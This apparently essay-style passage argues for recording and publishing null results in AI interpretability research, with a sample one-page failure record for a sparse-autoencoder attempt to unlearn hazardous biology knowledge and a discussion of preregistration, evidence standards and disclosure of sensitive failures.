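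In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) calls for databases of null results that AI systems can read. Each entry would give the hypothesis, the protocol, the outcome, the effect size with its interval, a link to any preregistration, and the source of the data. Chauhan worries that AI systems that read mostly papers with positive results will keep proposing ideas that have already failed. For instance, a system asked how to improve self-control might recommend research on ego depletion, the theory that using willpower leaves less of it, because it found the early successes but not the large replication that failed. Chauhan estimates that searching for papers, summarising them and judging the results could together more than double the bias toward positive results, but the estimate comes from multiplying three assumed factors, not from measuring a system.

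Lee is more optimistic about AI. Lee thinks leaving failures unpublished used to make sense because finding a relevant one often took longer than repeating the experiment. If an experiment takes 100 hours and there is a 5% chance that someone has published a failure that would make it unnecessary, it is worth searching for up to five hours. A person might need longer than that to look through thousands of reports, but a language model can do it in minutes. AI agents also make experiments easier to repeat, which Lee's argument doesn't take into account. Searching will still usually take less time than repeating an experiment that needs a lot of computing time or a person's judgement.

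### Which practices are known to help?

The best evidence comes from psychology. In a format called Registered Reports, a journal agrees to publish a study before anyone knows the result. Lee reports that Scheel and colleagues found positive results in 44% of 71 such papers, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary ones. Publication bias probably explains some of the difference, but perhaps not all of it, because researchers may choose this format more often for ideas they doubt.

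Frozen predictions, ledgers and full reports of a search have led researchers to publish failures. None of these studies shows that the practice made the research more accurate, because none compares it with similar projects that didn't use the practice. Researchers who keep a ledger may be more careful to begin with. Laboratories have also shared negative results through informal updates, but nobody has measured how much repeated work this prevented.

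There is less evidence for the larger proposals. Lan and colleagues' website has no users yet, and Chauhan's databases are also only a proposal. Lee suggests testing whether language models predict clinical trial outcomes better when they can read about earlier failures, but has not run the test. Interpretability researchers could run a similar test by giving AI research agents failure reports for half of their projects and counting how often the agents repeat a known mistake in each half. Kendiukhov's system already used its own negative results to avoid redundant tests, but there was no comparison to show how much this helped.

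### A one-page failure record

A group can make its failures useful by writing one page for each failed intervention and publishing it with the code. The record below covers Farrell and colleagues' attempt to remove hazardous biological knowledge with a sparse autoencoder. Its entry for the suspected cause comes from *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025), which proposes a different way of choosing and clamping features.

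| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Certain features carry hazardous biological knowledge, so suppressing them removes it and leaves other knowledge intact. |
| Tool | Sparse autoencoder features that are often active on hazardous biology text and rarely on ordinary text |
| Method of intervening | Clamp each feature to a fixed value wherever it is active |
| Strength and site | Feature 9163 at layer 9 of 18 in gemma-2b-it, at zero and at increasingly negative values; then 10, 20 or 50 features at once in gemma-2-2b-it |
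| Prediction | Accuracy falls on hazardous biology questions, with smaller side effects than RMU has. |
| Controls | RMU, randomly chosen features, and questions on unrelated subjects |
| Result | Setting feature 9163 to zero changed nothing noticeable. Strong negative clamps suppressed answers, but clamping many features had side effects similar to or larger than RMU's. |
| Suspected cause | The researchers chose features by how often they were active, and clamped them regardless of context. |
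| Beliefs before and after | 60% before, 45% after (invented) |
| What would change the verdict | A clamp that beats RMU on both hazardous and general knowledge by a margin fixed in advance, in several models, while equally strong clamps on random features fail |

The fall from 60% to 45% depends on the assumption that clamping would do no better than RMU 50% of the time if the hypothesis were true, and 90% of the time if it were false. Only the researchers could have given their real beliefs, and only before the experiment. The prediction is also a reconstruction, which is why it is best to fill in both fields early.

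Readers can use the last field to see which later results matter. Khoriaty and colleagues' clamp wouldn't change this verdict, because its lead over RMU could be due to chance. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) tests a more promising repair. The method selects features that respond consistently to different versions of the target text and only weakly to background text, and the paper also uses RMU as a baseline.

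This field overlaps with a recommendation in *Position* that researchers explain how their conclusions would change if an assumption failed. Lee also wants them to classify each failure as a faulty method, a negative result from a sound test, or unclear. The unlearning experiment is unclear, at least as a test of whether the features carry the knowledge, because either the features or the clamps could have caused the failure.

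### Objections to recording failures

Much interpretability research is exploratory, and researchers can't register predictions about patterns they haven't noticed yet. But a group can explore one batch of data freely and then register what it expects to find in the next. It can also revise its plan openly. *Reading the Gate* kept all seven versions of its plan, including one that was written after the first results and set the criteria for experiments that hadn't begun. A group that wants to check its results as they come in can use Asiaee's confidence sequences, which keep the statistics valid.

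Plans can still go wrong. Zavattari and colleagues' stopping rule, for example, didn't cover the outcome they got. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes preregistration as "a claim about ordering" and lists where the researchers had seen some of the material before registering their plan, so readers can decide how much to discount the affected results.

A more serious problem is that outsiders often can't check when a group made its predictions. In many of these studies, the group kept its plans in private logs or version-control systems, where the owner can change the dates. Some papers acknowledge this. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) calls its plan "internal pre-specification, not a public registration", and *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) notes that no third party certified its dates.

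Public registration solves much of this problem with little effort. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, registered four experiments on a public site before querying any model. The registration included a hash of the question set, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. When Naboulsi had to replace 45 questions, he kept the original file so anyone could compare the two. He had also written a title for each experiment to use if the result was null. One main prediction failed, and the paper reports it as a null result. But registration can't prove that a researcher hadn't already seen the data, or stop someone from registering ten plans and mentioning only one.

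Lee warns that a large number of careless failure reports might do more harm than the current lack of reports. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that inconclusive results should stay inconclusive. A database could therefore require a positive control and a confidence interval before a failure counts as evidence. The same rule would have to apply to successes to avoid creating a new bias. Suppose that eight of the 15 failed flattery experiments had no working positive control, while all five successful ones did. The success rate among the usable experiments would be 5 in 12, or 42%, instead of 25%.

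Software can do some of the checking. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) tests an AI reviewer that reruns the code behind interpretability reports. One report's conclusion was that the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit whose measured performance was −4.2%. The reviewer's judgments matched those of human experts much less often when it couldn't run the code, so research groups have good reason to publish code with every failure record.

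The hardest objection to answer is that careers depend on successes. Lan and colleagues hope that researchers could build a public portfolio of reviews and negative results, much as programmers do with code. But Lee notes that the pressure to produce successes will remain unless hiring and promotion committees value such work, and neither paper gives evidence that they will. Until then, it helps to make failures quick to record. A researcher who has already run the experiment can probably fill in a one-page record in an hour or two, whereas a paper may take months.

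Some failures are sensitive. A report that a model still knows how to make toxins after unlearning could help someone recover that knowledge if it included the exact steps for doing so. The researchers can publish the hypothesis, method and result but withhold those steps, or tell the developer first and wait for a fix. Waiting helps less with open-weight models, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Companies may also want to hide failures from competitors, which is reasonable for a failed product idea but not for a safety method that other developers still rely on.
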